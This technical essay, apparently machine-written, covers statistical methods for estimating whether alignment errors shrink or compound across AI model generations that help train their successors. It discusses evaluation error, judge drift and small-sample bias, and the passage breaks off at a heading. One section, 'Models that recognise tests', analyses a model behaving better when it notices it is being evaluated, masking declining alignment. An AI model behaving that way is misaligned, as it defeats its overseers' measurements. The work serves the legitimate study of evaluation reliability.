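# Estimating contraction rate, noise and fixed point from short alignment time series

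## The model of succession and what the data must decide

AI companies now use their current models to help build their next ones. A model's alignment is the degree to which its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. If a new model's alignment depends partly on the alignment of the model that helped build it, an error in one generation can shrink, persist or grow in the next. The outcome depends on how strongly alignment returns to a stable level, where that level lies, and how much alignment varies at random between generations. Researchers have to estimate these quantities from a short and noisy record, perhaps fewer than ten generations long. Econometricians, ecologists and evolutionary biologists have worked on the same estimation problem for decades.

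### How one generation helps to train the next

A model can help train its successor by writing the training code, running the experiments that settle the design, producing training examples or grading the successor's answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its merged code in May 2026. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research and development that Anthropic measured.

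This is not yet recursive self-improvement in the full sense, which Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes as an AI system creating a better AI system, which creates a better one still, and so on. He also recounts that a working group on the subject had trouble agreeing how much human help the term allows. The statistical problem doesn't depend on the answer, because it arises whenever one model's alignment has some influence on the next model's. A chain of models connected in this way is a lineage.

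Anthropic describes two ways alignment could go if models built their successors outright. The models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have not, or the rare misalignment of present models might compound from one successor to the next. The company adds that developers may fail to build the tools needed to learn "which trendline we are actually on". Conitzer thinks the field lacks even clear frameworks for the likely outcomes.

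### The basin of attraction

A standard source for the optimistic view is Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). He uses "corrigible" broadly, for a system that helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes and stay in control of it. Agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their preferences. If an agent has acquired a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion will persist in its successors, or drift further if they also pass on their values inaccurately.

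Christiano argued that a corrigible agent breaks this pattern because it prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it can infer that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. A neighbourhood of imperfect starting points then leads to the same place, and he called this neighbourhood a broad basin of attraction. He compared such a lineage to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no harm, rather than along a balance beam.

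This claim is about the succession map, the rule that gives a generation's expected alignment score from its predecessor's score. A fixed point is a score that the map returns unchanged. Small errors correct themselves if the map moves every score near the fixed point closer to it. In the balance-beam case, the map also has a fixed point, but it moves nearby scores away from it.

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* gives three conditions for the optimistic case. The AI must be willing to have its goals updated, the updating must aim at human values, and repeated updates must make net progress toward full alignment without leaving the basin on the way. A time series can provide evidence about only the third condition. Net progress depends on the map, but staying in the basin also depends on the size of the random steps, so an estimate of the contraction rate alone would not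 show whether the condition holds.

### The linear model

The simplest succession map that can express all of this is a straight line with noise:

x(t+1) = θ + a(x(t) − θ) + w(t+1)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

Here t counts generations, and x(t) is the alignment score, the true level of the trait in generation t, where higher is better. The fixed point is θ. The retention factor a is the share of a deviation from θ that survives one generation, and the contraction rate, 1 − a, is the share removed. Each new training run adds a real random change w, with mean zero and standard deviation q, the generation noise. An evaluator records the measured score y(t), which differs from x(t) by a random term v(t), with mean zero and standard deviation r, the evaluation error. All these random terms are assumed to be independent of one another, and usually normally distributed.

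Training noise carries over to later generations, while testing noise affects only the score being measured. For example, if a = 0.9 and training noise leaves one generation 0.1 too low, the next generation inherits a shortfall of 0.09.

Multiplying out the first equation gives x(t+1) = b + a·x(t) + w(t+1), where the intercept b equals (1 − a)θ. Ecologists fit these equations to animal populations, with the true abundance as x and the yearly count as y. In AI research, *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes the drift of a self-improving system in the same form, with a fixed point when the factor is below 1. However, its experiments follow a single model through up to 20 rounds of revising its answers, and each round is a much smaller step than a generation.

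A straight line makes sense only if the score is on an unbounded scale, such as log-odds. If a model behaves as intended in a share p of test scenarios, its score is ln(p/(1 − p)), and raising the score by 1 multiplies the odds of good behaviour by about 2.7.

The numerical example used throughout has a = 0.9, q = 0.1 and r = 0.1 for each evaluation, with the origin of the scale chosen so that θ = 0. An evaluator follows each lineage through eight transitions, which gives nine scores including the first. One lineage starts 1 above the fixed point and another starts 0.2 above it. Starting the same distance below would give the mirror image.

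To make the units concrete, suppose the fixed point corresponds to good behaviour in 99 percent of scenarios, or a failure rate of 1 percent. The far start then has a failure rate of about 0.4 percent and the near start about 0.8 percent. An evaluation error of 0.1 is quite good at that level. Even if sampling were the only source of error, achieving it would take about 10,000 independent scenarios.

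### Contraction, random walk and runaway

Applying the map t times gives the expected distance from the fixed point:

E[x(t)] − θ = aᵗ(x(0) − θ)

When a lies between 0 and 1, this distance shrinks by the same proportion in every generation. Its half-life, the number of generations in which half of a deviation disappears, is ln 2/(−ln a). For a = 0.9 that comes to 6.6 generations, so eight transitions cover little more than one half-life. (A negative a above −1 also contracts, but the score overshoots the fixed point each time.)

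The lineage never comes to rest, because each generation adds fresh noise. Eventually the noise coming in balances the noise dying out. If V is the long-run variance of x, then one more generation must leave it unchanged, so V = a²V + q². Solving for V and taking the square root gives the long-run spread:

q/√(1 − a²)

In the example this is 0.23, more than twice the noise of a single generation. A lineage that starts at distance 0.2 is therefore already within the range where it would fluctuate indefinitely.

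When a = 1, every change is kept. The score follows a random walk, and its spread after t generations is q√t, which grows without limit. The fixed point drops out of the equation, since a(x − θ) + θ is then x. If the intercept b is not zero, the score also moves by b per generation on average, so a negative b produces a steady decline with no lower limit.

When a is greater than 1, deviations from the fixed point θ grow. The fixed point still exists, but only a lineage that started exactly on it and had no noise would stay there. With a = 1.1, the expected distance from θ doubles about every 7.3 generations. For a lineage that starts close to θ, the first few random steps largely determine whether it moves away upward or downward.

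The table compares the three cases after eight generations, with q = 0.1 in each. The last column is the standard deviation of the true score around its expected value.

| Retention factor a | Expected distance, start at 1 | Expected distance, start at 0.2 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1.1 | 2.14 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The three futures separate fairly well from the far start, but from the near start they differ by about as much as the noise within any one of them.

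### Where the fixed point lies

A retention factor below 1 means that the lineage settles, but not necessarily at a good level of alignment. In the example, both lineages lose alignment as they contract because both start above θ.

A model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows how the contraction rate alone can mislead. Alignment τ is a proportion between 0 and 1. Human verification effort T raises it and drift pressure D lowers it, so it changes at the rate T − τ(T + D) and has a steady state of T/(T + D). Observed once per generation, this process is a linear map with retention factor a = e^−(T+D), so more drift means faster contraction. With T and D both at 0.1 per generation, alignment settles at 0.5 with a = 0.82. If D rises to 0.3, alignment settles at 0.25 with a = 0.67. With no verification and D back at 0.1, a is about 0.90, almost the same as in the running example, but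 the fixed point is zero alignment. Someone who estimated only the contraction rate would find all three lineages reassuringly stable, and the second the most stable.

Erosion can also come from competition between systems. In the population model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), human control can favour aligned AI types for a time. If people later reward aligned and self-directed systems equally, every aligned type's share of the population falls on average, and it falls faster when there are more AI generations per human generation.

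Much of the argument about Christiano's basin is also about where the fixed point lies. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) points out that the overseer's own values may be distorted, for instance by ignorance or innocent mistakes. A corrigible AI that converges on those values is safe only if the overseer and the AI together also converge on better ones, which would require a second basin.

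Jeremy Gillen (2025) raises a different objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He compares AI development to building a cargo ship that engineers can test only on a lake. They can fix the leaks and the drag through testing, but to predict the effects of ten years of wear and an ocean storm, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. He expects work on AI systems to remove the flaws that tests can reveal and then to run out of evidence before it reaches the flaws that matter most. In the linear model, the measured score really would contract toward a high fixed point, but it would not measure the trait that people care about. Gillen grants that each repaired flaw improves the odds a little. He thinks the approach is almost sure to fail, but he bases this on his own attempts to imagine flaws that testing would miss, and he concedes that the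 exercise could lead him to overestimate the risk.

His objection applies to any single score, because alignment has many parts that need not move together. Sahoo and colleagues combine four kinds of drift into one index and report that their system satisfied 99.6 percent of its constraints. All 170 violations occurred in the truthfulness tests, with none in code or mathematics. Using one number per generation keeps the statistics tractable but hides such differences. The linear model also assumes that the pull is proportional to the distance, which fails for nonlinear maps, and that a and θ stay the same when developers change their training recipe.

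### Two kinds of identifiability

A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited perfect data of the given kind would determine its value. The retention factor a is identifiable when it lies between 0 and 1 and the lineage has settled down. It then equals the covariance between scores two generations apart divided by the covariance between scores one generation apart. Evaluation error does not affect this ratio because no generation inherits it. When a = 1, scores are not pulled toward any fixed point, so no amount of data can determine θ.

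A parameter is practically identifiable only if the available data also determine its value closely enough to be useful. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, make a similar distinction between "identifiability" with perfect data and "estimability" with the data one has.

The standard error of an estimate is the typical amount by which the estimate would vary if the same lineage could be run many times with fresh noise. As a rough rule, the data count against any value more than two standard errors from the estimate.

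The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the observed scores under the model with those values. The usual estimate is the set of values with the highest likelihood. A sharp peak in the likelihood means a small standard error. A likelihood ridge is a line of different combinations of values that fit almost equally well, so the data are not enough to distinguish between them.

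Auger-Méthé and colleagues simulated series from the linear model, with a = 0.7 and the starting point known, and found that the estimates were often far from the truth even with 100 observations per series. In the problem cases they examined, the likelihood was flat in places and sometimes had two peaks. These problems were worst when measurement error exceeded the real random change, and using 500 observations per series did not entirely remove them.

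Suppose an evaluator of the two example lineages could see the true scores without error and already knew the fixed point θ. The standard error of a would then be roughly q divided by the square root of the summed squared distances from θ, taken over the eight generations that have a successor. For the lineage that starts at distance 1, this gives about 0.05, so the contraction rate of 0.1 is about two standard errors from zero. For the lineage that starts at distance 0.2, it gives about 0.17, which is larger than the contraction rate. These figures, like others for this example, are large-sample approximations, and eight transitions are a small sample. A real evaluator would also have to estimate θ, and would see y instead of x.

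## Separating real change from evaluation error

When a measured score drops by 0.2 from one generation to the next, the model may have become less aligned, or the evaluation may have come out low by chance. The drop alone doesn't show which happened, but later scores help because the next generation inherits most of a real loss and none of an evaluation error. Any method that uses a single score per generation must rely on this difference to separate the generation noise q from the evaluation error r.

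### How a long series determines a, q and r

Suppose a lineage has run long enough to settle around its fixed point. Its true score then has the long-run variance V = q²/(1 − a²). Write C0 for the variance of the measured scores, C1 for the covariance between scores one generation apart, and C2 for the covariance between scores two generations apart. Statisticians call these autocovariances. Under the linear model they are:

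C0 = V + r²

C1 = aV

C2 = a²V

Evaluation error enters only the variance, and each extra generation of separation multiplies the covariance by a. That leaves three equations with three unknowns, which can be solved one after another:

a = C2/C1

V = C1/a

r² = C0 − V

q² = V(1 − a²)

In the running example, C0 is 0.0626, C1 is 0.0474 and C2 is 0.0426. The ratio C2/C1 gives a = 0.9, which then gives V = 0.0526. The resulting estimates of r² and q² are both 0.01, the correct values.

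The method fails when a = 0. Each generation then inherits nothing from the one before, so real changes are as independent between generations as evaluation errors are. C1 and C2 are both zero, and their ratio is undefined. The variance C0 still gives the sum q² + r², but not q² and r² separately. For example, generation noise of 0.14 with perfect evaluation fits exactly as well as identical generations with an evaluation error of 0.14.

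Ecologists met this problem in animal counts. They call a population's tendency to return to a stable size density dependence, so strong density dependence corresponds to a retention factor near 0. Knape (2008), in *Estimability of density dependence in models of time series data*, showed that identifiability fails at specific parameter values when all three quantities are unknown. His simulations also showed estimation problems at other values. As long as populations return without overshooting, stronger density dependence is harder to estimate. The problem disappears if the ecologist knows the true observation error variance.

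If r is known, the evaluator can subtract r² from C0 to get V, and then calculate a = C1/(C0 − r²). When a = 0, this ratio is zero rather than undefined, and all the remaining variance comes from q.

The table gives large-sample approximations to the standard error of a from a settled lineage of 100 generations, with q = r = 0.1.

| True a | Standard error, r unknown | Standard error, r known |
|---|---|---|
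| 0.9 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

If a lineage retains only 30 percent of a deviation, an evaluator who doesn't know r can learn almost nothing about a from 100 generations. The running example is easier because it contracts slowly, so a long series can separate the two noises even when r is unknown. But even then, the standard error after 100 generations is about half the contraction rate, and no AI lineage will have 100 generations soon.

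### What happens when the evaluator ignores evaluation error

The simplest way to estimate a is to regress each score on the one before it. With perfect evaluation and a long series, the slope of that regression is a. With evaluation error it is

C1/C0 = a × V/(V + r²)

V/(V + r²) is the share of the measured variance that is real. In the running example it is 0.84, so the slope falls from 0.9 to about 0.76. The apparent contraction rate is 0.24 per generation instead of 0.1, and the apparent half-life is 2.5 generations instead of 6.6. Statisticians call this effect attenuation. A longer series does not correct it, because the estimate still converges to the wrong value.

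If one generation's evaluation comes out too high by luck, the next score will probably be lower, since the luck doesn't repeat. The regression treats that fall as the lineage returning to its fixed point.

This attenuation is smaller when the true scores range more widely, as they do in a lineage that starts far from the fixed point. Suppose an evaluator knows θ and regresses each measured distance from it on the previous one. For the lineage that starts 1 above the fixed point, the squared true distances over eight generations sum to about 4.5 on average, and evaluation error adds only 0.08, so the slope is about 0.88. For the lineage that starts at 0.2, the true distances contribute only about 0.37 and evaluation error again adds 0.08, so the slope falls to about 0.74.

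Evaluation error attenuates the regression slope, so a random walk can look like contraction too. The attenuation fades over a very long record because the true scores keep spreading out while the error stays the same size. When q = r, evaluation error multiplies the slope by roughly 0.6 with eight transitions and roughly 0.94 with 100.

Evaluators might hope to avoid this by looking at the changes between scores. In a random walk, each measured change is w(t+1) + v(t+1) − v(t). The error v(t+1) enters the next change with the opposite sign, so successive changes have a negative covariance of −r². Each change has variance q² + 2r². Their correlation is therefore

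−r²/(q² + 2r²)

which is −1/3 when q = r. Someone who assumed perfect evaluation would misread this badly. In a settled, contracting lineage without evaluation error, successive changes have a correlation of −(1 − a)/2, so a correlation of −1/3 would imply a = 1/3. The evaluator would conclude that two thirds of every deviation disappears in a generation, although in truth nothing pulls the score back at all.

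In the running example, which does contract, the correlation between successive changes is −0.34. The difference from −0.33 is far too small to detect in practice, so with evaluation error of this size the correlation hardly distinguishes slow contraction from none.

### Estimating both noises from one series

A model that includes both noises removes the attenuation in principle, but the evaluator must then estimate r from the same scores as a and q. Auger-Méthé and colleagues used simulations to measure how poor the estimates can be. They set a = 0.7 and r = 0.1 and fitted the model to 200 series of 100 observations for each of seven values of q from 0.01 to 1, so evaluation error ranged from ten times the generation noise to a tenth of it.

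They then reconstructed the true scores twice, once with the estimated parameters and once with the correct ones. In 29.6 percent of the fits, the reconstruction error was more than 50 percent larger with the estimated parameters than with the correct ones. Many estimates of r and a were near zero. When the estimate of r is near zero, the fitted model treats every measurement as exact, so the reconstructed scores follow the measured ones.

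In the hardest setting, q = 0.01, only about 2 percent of the measured variance is real, and successive scores have a correlation of about 0.013. Chance alone produces correlations of around 0.1 in a series of 100 scores and around 0.045 in a series of 500. Detecting the true correlation reliably would take more than 20,000 scores. This explains why, even with 500 observations, many fits put r near zero, overestimated q and underestimated a when r was at least five times q.

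Estimation worked better with a = 0.99 and in a simpler model that fixed a at 1, which is encouraging for slow contraction. But when evaluation error was ten times the generation noise, some fits still estimated a to be near 0 for series that retained 99 percent of every deviation. In an alignment series, such an error would make something close to a random walk look like perfect self-correction.

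In a problem series with r = 0.1 and q = 0.05, Auger-Méthé and colleagues found a diagonal ridge in the likelihood, along which a larger q with a smaller r fitted about as well as the reverse. When they supplied the true scores, the ridge became a single peak. They also cite 2006 work by the ecologist Brian Dennis and co-authors, who found that the likelihood tends to have several peaks, including one where all the variation is real change and another where it is all observation error. If the measurements are noisy enough, one of these two extremes can even be the best fit.

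Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior distribution for each parameter, did not solve the problem. Auger-Méthé and colleagues used deliberately vague priors, and only 37 of the 1,400 fits failed the usual convergence check. The rest looked sound, with a single peak and no estimates stuck at zero, but the peak was often far from the true value. An analyst would have had less warning of a bad estimate than with maximum likelihood.

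Researchers tracked 15 polar bears on drifting sea ice and tried to separate each bear's own movement from the drift, which satellites measure imprecisely. For three bears, the fit put the error in the drift data near zero. Those bears had walked on the same ice as the others, so there was no reason for their drift data to be more accurate. They also had some of the highest estimates of energy spent. Evaluators can make the same check on an alignment series. If the fit gives r near zero but each score comes from a finite set of scenarios, the estimate of r is wrong and the accompanying estimate of a is unreliable.

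### Repeated evaluations of each generation

When Auger-Méthé and colleagues supplied the correct r, the share of fits with badly inflated reconstruction errors fell from 29.6 to 5.0 percent. The obvious way to estimate r is to evaluate the same model more than once. The model's weights don't change between repeats, so any scatter among its scores must come from the evaluation.

Dennis, Ponciano and Taper (2010), in *Replicated sampling increases efficiency in monitoring biological populations*, developed this remedy for animal counts. They extended the standard population model to accept several counts from each sampling date, made at the same time or within a short interval. The repeated counts considerably improved the estimates, especially of how much of the observed variability was real change and how much was observation error. They also noted that some monitoring programmes already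 collect repeated samples but merge them into one figure before analysis, which discards much of this information.

AI evaluators can easily make the same mistake. If the evaluator in the running example publishes only one overall score for the 10,000 scenarios, nobody can check that figure. Dividing the scenarios into five random batches and publishing all five scores would keep the average as precise as before, and the scatter among the batches would give a direct estimate of the error in that average without running any more scenarios.

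The estimate of r needs to be fairly good, as Knape warned when he recommended direct estimates of observation variance. Suppose the true r in the running example is 0.1, but the evaluator uses a different value in the correction a = C1/(C0 − r²). Assuming r = 0.05 gives a = 0.79, which leaves much of the attenuation uncorrected. Assuming 0.12 gives 0.98, close to a random walk, and assuming 0.14 gives 1.10, which the evaluator would report as a runaway lineage. In a long series the evaluator could use C2 to detect these mistakes, because the ratio C2/C1 does not involve r, but nine scores are far too few for that check.

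Additional repeats help measure the error and also reduce it. With five full evaluations of each of nine generations, the scatter determines r to within about 12 percent, and the error of each generation's average falls to about 0.045. The uncorrected slope in a settled lineage is then already 0.87, and correcting it with a value of r that is 12 percent too high gives 0.91. With only two evaluations per generation, r is uncertain by about 24 percent, and correcting with an overestimate of that size gives 0.95. On a fixed budget, more repeats mean a shorter series, and the best balance depends on the ratio of the two noises.

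A formula for sampling error is a poor substitute for repeating the evaluation. It accounts for variation in which scenarios were sampled, but not for inconsistent grading or sensitivity to the exact wording of the instructions. An evaluator who relies on it will tend to set r too low.

### Errors that every repeat shares

Repeats reveal only the errors that differ between them. If one judge grades every repeat, or every repeat uses the same flawed scenarios, they all share an error. A fuller model of the i-th evaluation of generation t is

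yᵢ(t) = x(t) + c(t) + vᵢ(t)

where c(t) is the shared part, or bias, and vᵢ(t) differs from repeat to repeat. Averaging many repeats removes v and leaves x + c. What this does to the estimates depends on how c changes from generation to generation.

A constant bias is relatively harmless because it shifts only the estimated fixed point. If every score is too high by 0.3, the measured series contracts at the true rate toward θ + 0.3, and the estimates of a and q stay correct. The shift can still make an unsafe level look safe. In the running example, a bias of 0.3 turns a long-run failure rate of 1 percent into a measured rate of about 0.74 percent.

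A bias that varies independently between generations distorts the estimates in the same way as ordinary evaluation error, but repeating the evaluation doesn't reveal it. This could happen if the evaluator writes a new test for each generation and some versions are easier than others. If their difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope in a settled lineage stays at 0.76 however many repeats the evaluator runs. The repeats would agree almost perfectly, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that r was negligible.

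An evaluation bias that drifts, for instance because a judge's standards slowly shift, carries over from one evaluation to the next just as real change does. If the lineage and the judge's bias both follow random walks with steps of 0.1, the measured score follows a random walk with steps of 0.14, and no analysis of the scores alone can determine how much of the movement comes from each. If the lineage contracts while the judge's bias keeps drifting, the measured score never settles, which hides the contraction.

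An evaluation bias that grows steadily looks like drift. Suppose the bias increases by g every generation. For a lineage on a random walk with intercept b, the measured intercept is b + g, so a judge that becomes 0.05 more lenient each generation exactly cancels a real decline of 0.05 per generation. For a contracting lineage, the measured scores contract toward a moving target, θ + gt, so a lineage at its fixed point appears to keep improving if g is positive.

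### Changing reviewers in a deployed AI agent

Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied such a case with real data in *Reliability of AI Agents*. The company micro1 uses an AI agent to interview job applicants by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, on nine aspects such as latency and conversation structure. Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch and worked alone until late May, when a stricter reviewer, B, joined and took roughly half of each batch.

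The raw average stayed almost flat, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. Zhang and Esposito compared A's and B's scores on interviews from the same batches and found that B's were 0.79 standard deviations lower. After they adjusted for this, the agent was improving by 0.102 standard deviations a month, with a standard error of 0.021. Between early May and early August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the change in who was scoring lowered the raw average by 0.34, which hid most of the improvement.

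One overall correction for strictness would not have been enough. B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than A on latency but barely lower on conversation structure, and was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0 percent of recordings against A's 5.0 percent. The gap between the two on the overall index also varied from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches, more than chance would explain. A's scores alone need no adjustment, which makes them a useful check, and they show an improvement of 0.124 a month. But neither comparison would have revealed whether both reviewers had become more lenient together, and Zhang and Esposito say that such a shared drift would be indistinguishable from a change in the agent.

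Zhang and Esposito then fitted a random walk plus measurement error to the adjusted batch scores. They took the measurement error from the scatter of individual recordings, as Dennis and colleagues recommend, rather than estimating it from the series, so only the size of the real random steps remained to be estimated. Excluding the known software releases, the standard deviation of a week's movement was 0.086, with a 95 percent interval from 0.041 to 0.180. From this they calculated that an evaluation stays useful for about five weeks, with an interval from 1 to 21 weeks. By then, the uncertainty about the agent's reliability equals the largest change they had seen around a release.

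Even with 14 batches, good information about measurement error and a model with no contraction rate to estimate, the size of the random steps remains uncertain by a factor of about four. The estimate also depends heavily on a single jump in late May. Allowing for that jump separately reduced the best estimate of the remaining weekly movement to zero. The jump may have come from an unrecorded change by the company, an update by the supplier of the underlying model, or a change in the mix of applicants, but it was not possible to determine which.

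The series follows one product through updates, and no version trained the next, so it isn't a lineage. The model fixes a at 1, so it cannot provide evidence for or against contraction. The series is useful here mainly because it shows the size of the reviewer effect. Changes from batch to batch explained 1.4 percent of the variation in individual scores, while batch changes and reviewers together explained 16.2 percent.

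Zhang and Esposito extend their advice to AI models that grade other models. They count each version of such a judge as a separate rater, so an unannounced upgrade has the same effect as a new reviewer. They recommend that two raters score a shared part of every batch and that at least one rater score every batch.

### Running one test on every generation

Evaluators of AI models can often do better than this, because they can retest any old model whose weights were kept. An ecologist can't recount last decade's birds, but an AI company can run the same test items on all nine generations in one session, with one version of the judge. If that judge is equally lenient toward every generation, its bias is constant and only shifts θ.

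Sometimes the test has to change, perhaps because an outside company withdraws the old judge. The evaluator can then run both versions on some of the same models and use the average difference as an offset to join the two series. With r = 0.1 for each version, the uncertainty in the offset is 0.14 with one shared model and 0.07 with four. Any error in the offset shifts every later score by the same amount, which looks like a lasting jump in alignment. In the near-start lineage, the expected decline over all eight generations is only 0.11, so even four shared models may not be enough.

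If fixed test items enter the training data of later generations, scores on them will rise while behaviour elsewhere stays the same. Keeping some items secret and adding new ones alongside the old helps detect this, but it adds another point where scores from different tests must be linked. A judge may also be more lenient toward some generations than others, for example because it favours the style of models that resemble it. Scores near the ceiling of a test cause a different distortion, which can look like contraction.

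### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices, its measured score is higher than its true score, and every repeat has the same bias. Re-running the old models doesn't correct this, since each has its own level of awareness.

If a model recognises a share s of the test scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured failure rate is (1 − s) times the true rate. When failures are rare, this raises the score by about −ln(1 − s), which is about 0.69 if the model recognises half of the scenarios.

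Suppose that the far-start lineage recognises 10 percent of the scenarios in its first generation and 50 percent in its ninth. Its bias grows by 0.59 over the eight transitions, while its true score falls by 0.57 on average as it contracts toward the fixed point. These changes almost cancel, so the measured failure rate stays at about 0.33 percent throughout, even though the true rate rises from about 0.37 to 0.65 percent. The lineage would appear to have settled at a score more than 1 above its actual fixed point, and repeating the evaluation would not correct this. These recognition shares are hypothetical, but the measured scores would not rule them out.

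Evidence from outside the test can help, especially from ordinary use, where there are fewer cues that the model is being tested. Zhang and Esposito found that job applicants' support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which agrees with the improvement in the adjusted scores. They claim agreement only in direction, because the share of dissatisfied applicants who complain may also have changed.

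## Why short series make contraction look too fast

Even if an evaluator sees the true scores exactly, the contraction rate estimated from a short series will be too high on average. Marcet and Jarocinski (2020) trace this result to papers by Quenouille (1949) and Hurwicz (1950). In the running example, the error can be several times larger than the true contraction rate.

The usual estimate of a is still the slope from regressing each score on the previous one, a method called least squares.

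### How the average follows the sample

A random walk with only three scores shows the problem most clearly. The scores give two transitions, so the fitted line passes through both points exactly. Its slope, the estimate of a, is the second change divided by the first. The two changes are independent, so their ratio is as likely to be negative as positive, and the median estimate is 0 although the true value is 1. Half the time, the evaluator would conclude that the lineage removes all of a deviation in one generation or overshoots.

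In a longer series the effect is weaker but has the same cause. An evaluator who doesn't know the fixed point has to measure distances from the average of the observed scores, including the later ones. A random upward step in the lineage raises the later scores and with them the average, so the score just before the step lies lower relative to the average. Upward steps therefore tend to start below the average and downward steps above it, as they would if there were a real pull toward the average.

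A smaller bias remains even if the evaluator knows θ. Writing d(t) for the distance x(t) − θ and â for the estimate, the error is

â − a = Σ d(t)w(t+1) / Σ d(t)²

The numerator is zero on average. But random steps away from θ push the estimate up and also increase the later distances, which enter the denominator. Upward errors therefore have larger denominators than downward errors, so the average error is negative.

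In 1954 Marriott and Pope, and separately Kendall, published approximations to the bias. For a series with n transitions they are:

−2a/n if θ is known

−(1 + 3a)/n if θ is unknown

With a = 0.9 and n = 8, the bias is about −0.23 if θ is known and about −0.46 if it is unknown, so the average estimate would be 0.67 or 0.44. The half-life would appear to be 1.8 or 0.8 generations instead of 6.6. Averaging estimates from many equally short lineages would not remove the bias, and any evaluation error would lower the estimates further.

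### When the approximations are rough

Both formulas assume a large sample, and eight transitions of a slowly contracting lineage are far from one. The derivation uses a weighted sum of the correlations between scores at every separation that fits in the series. Yu (2012), in *Bias in the Estimation of the Mean Reversion Parameter in Continuous Time Models*, identifies the failing step as Marriott and Pope's replacement of this sum with the sum for an infinitely long series. The replacement is harmless if the correlations die out quickly, but with a = 0.9 the infinite sum is 19, while the sum over eight transitions is only about 6.

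The formulas also assume that the lineage's first score is a typical draw from the long-run distribution. Starting far from the fixed point θ reduces the bias, because the return toward θ is then large compared with the noise. A first-order calculation gives a bias of about −0.01 for the lineage that starts 1 above a known θ, and roughly −0.12 for the one that starts 0.2 above.

If θ is unknown, starting far from it helps less. The squared distances from θ sum to about 4.5, but those from the sample average sum to only about 0.3, because most of the lineage's scores lie on the same side of θ. The bias is then probably between −0.1 and −0.2, at least as large as the contraction rate.

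The starting point matters most when *a* is close to 1. *Jackknife Bias Reduction in Autoregressive Models with a Unit Root* (Chambers and Kyriacou, 2012) gives a bias of about −1.78/n for a random walk whose distances are measured from a starting point of zero. Yu found that the bias disappears as *a* approaches 1, as Hurwicz had conjectured. The two results differ because Yu's series start from the long-run distribution. That distribution becomes extremely wide as *a* approaches 1, so a typical series starts very far from θ and its slope is easy to estimate. There is no reason to expect a real lineage with *a* close to 1 to start so far away. Le Breton and Pham derived an exact formula for series that start at zero, including runaway series.

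When θ is unknown, Kendall's formula can instead underestimate the bias. Liu-Evans (2021), in *Improving the Estimation and Predictions of Small Time Series Models*, simulated series with n = 35 and a = 0.95. The estimates of a were too low by 0.128 on average, while the formula gives 0.110.

### Why more checkpoints do not replace more generations

Developers save many checkpoints, or intermediate versions, of a model during training. Scoring ten checkpoints per generation would give an evaluator with nine generations a longer series, but it would not reduce the bias, because the bias does not depend on the number of scores.

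Yu studied the bias in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a continuous-time version of the linear model in which the pull toward θ acts at every moment, with a speed of return κ. The retention factor over one generation is a = e^−κ, so a = 0.9 corresponds to κ = 0.105. When θ is known, a simple approximation to the bias in κ is about 2/T, where T is the total time the series covers. The bias hardly depends on the number of observations.

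Sampling more often helps little, because it shrinks each step as well as adding steps. Suppose the process is sampled ten times per generation, giving 80 transitions. The retention factor for each small step is 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.990, and the Marriott–Pope bias falls in size to −0.025, so the estimate is 0.965. The evaluator must then raise this estimate to the tenth power to get the retention factor for a whole generation. The result is 0.70, barely better than the 0.67 from one score per generation.

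In one of Yu's simulations, κ was 0.1 per year and the series covered three years. The estimate was too high by about 0.25, or 250 percent, whether the data were daily, weekly or monthly. Zhou and Yu (2010), in *Asymptotic Distributions of the Least Squares Estimator for Diffusion Processes*, found the same when θ was unknown. They compared 120 monthly, 520 weekly and 2,520 daily observations over the same ten-year span. The extra data barely changed the distribution of the error, so they improved neither the bias nor the precision.

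In a settled process the standard error of κ is approximately √(2κ/T), which also doesn't depend on the number of observations. In the example it is 0.16, about 1.5 times κ. Dense sampling gives a good estimate of the size of the random movements, since every small interval contains some, but estimating the pull requires a series long enough for deviations to disappear.

Yu also derived a better approximation for slow return, again with θ known and a settled start. If observations are frequent, the bias in κ is

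(1/T) × [2 − (1 − e^(−2κT))/(κT)]

For κ = 0.105 and T = 8, the improved formula gives a bias of 0.13, compared with 0.25 from the simple formula. The estimated speed of return would still be more than double the true speed on average. The true bias may be somewhat larger than 0.13, because in Yu's three-year case the improved formula gives 0.17 and the simulation gave 0.25. For unknown θ, Liu-Evans quotes an approximation of 4/T for a related interest-rate model, which would give 0.5 here.

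The comparison with checkpoints holds only if they sample one continuous process that moves alignment toward the fixed point throughout each generation. Real training runs may not work like that. If alignment changes only when one model is replaced by the next, the checkpoints after that point are repeated measurements of one score. They help reduce evaluation error but give no information about a. If alignment changes during training for other reasons, for instance because the model starts untrained and then learns, the checkpoints show how training works rather than how one generation affects the next. An estimate of κ from them could be precise without measuring contraction between generations.

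More models do help when a company uses each one to train the next, because each step is then a new generation. The span T counts generations rather than months, so sixteen short generations in a year are more informative than eight long ones, provided the same succession map applies to both.

### Corrections based on the size of the bias

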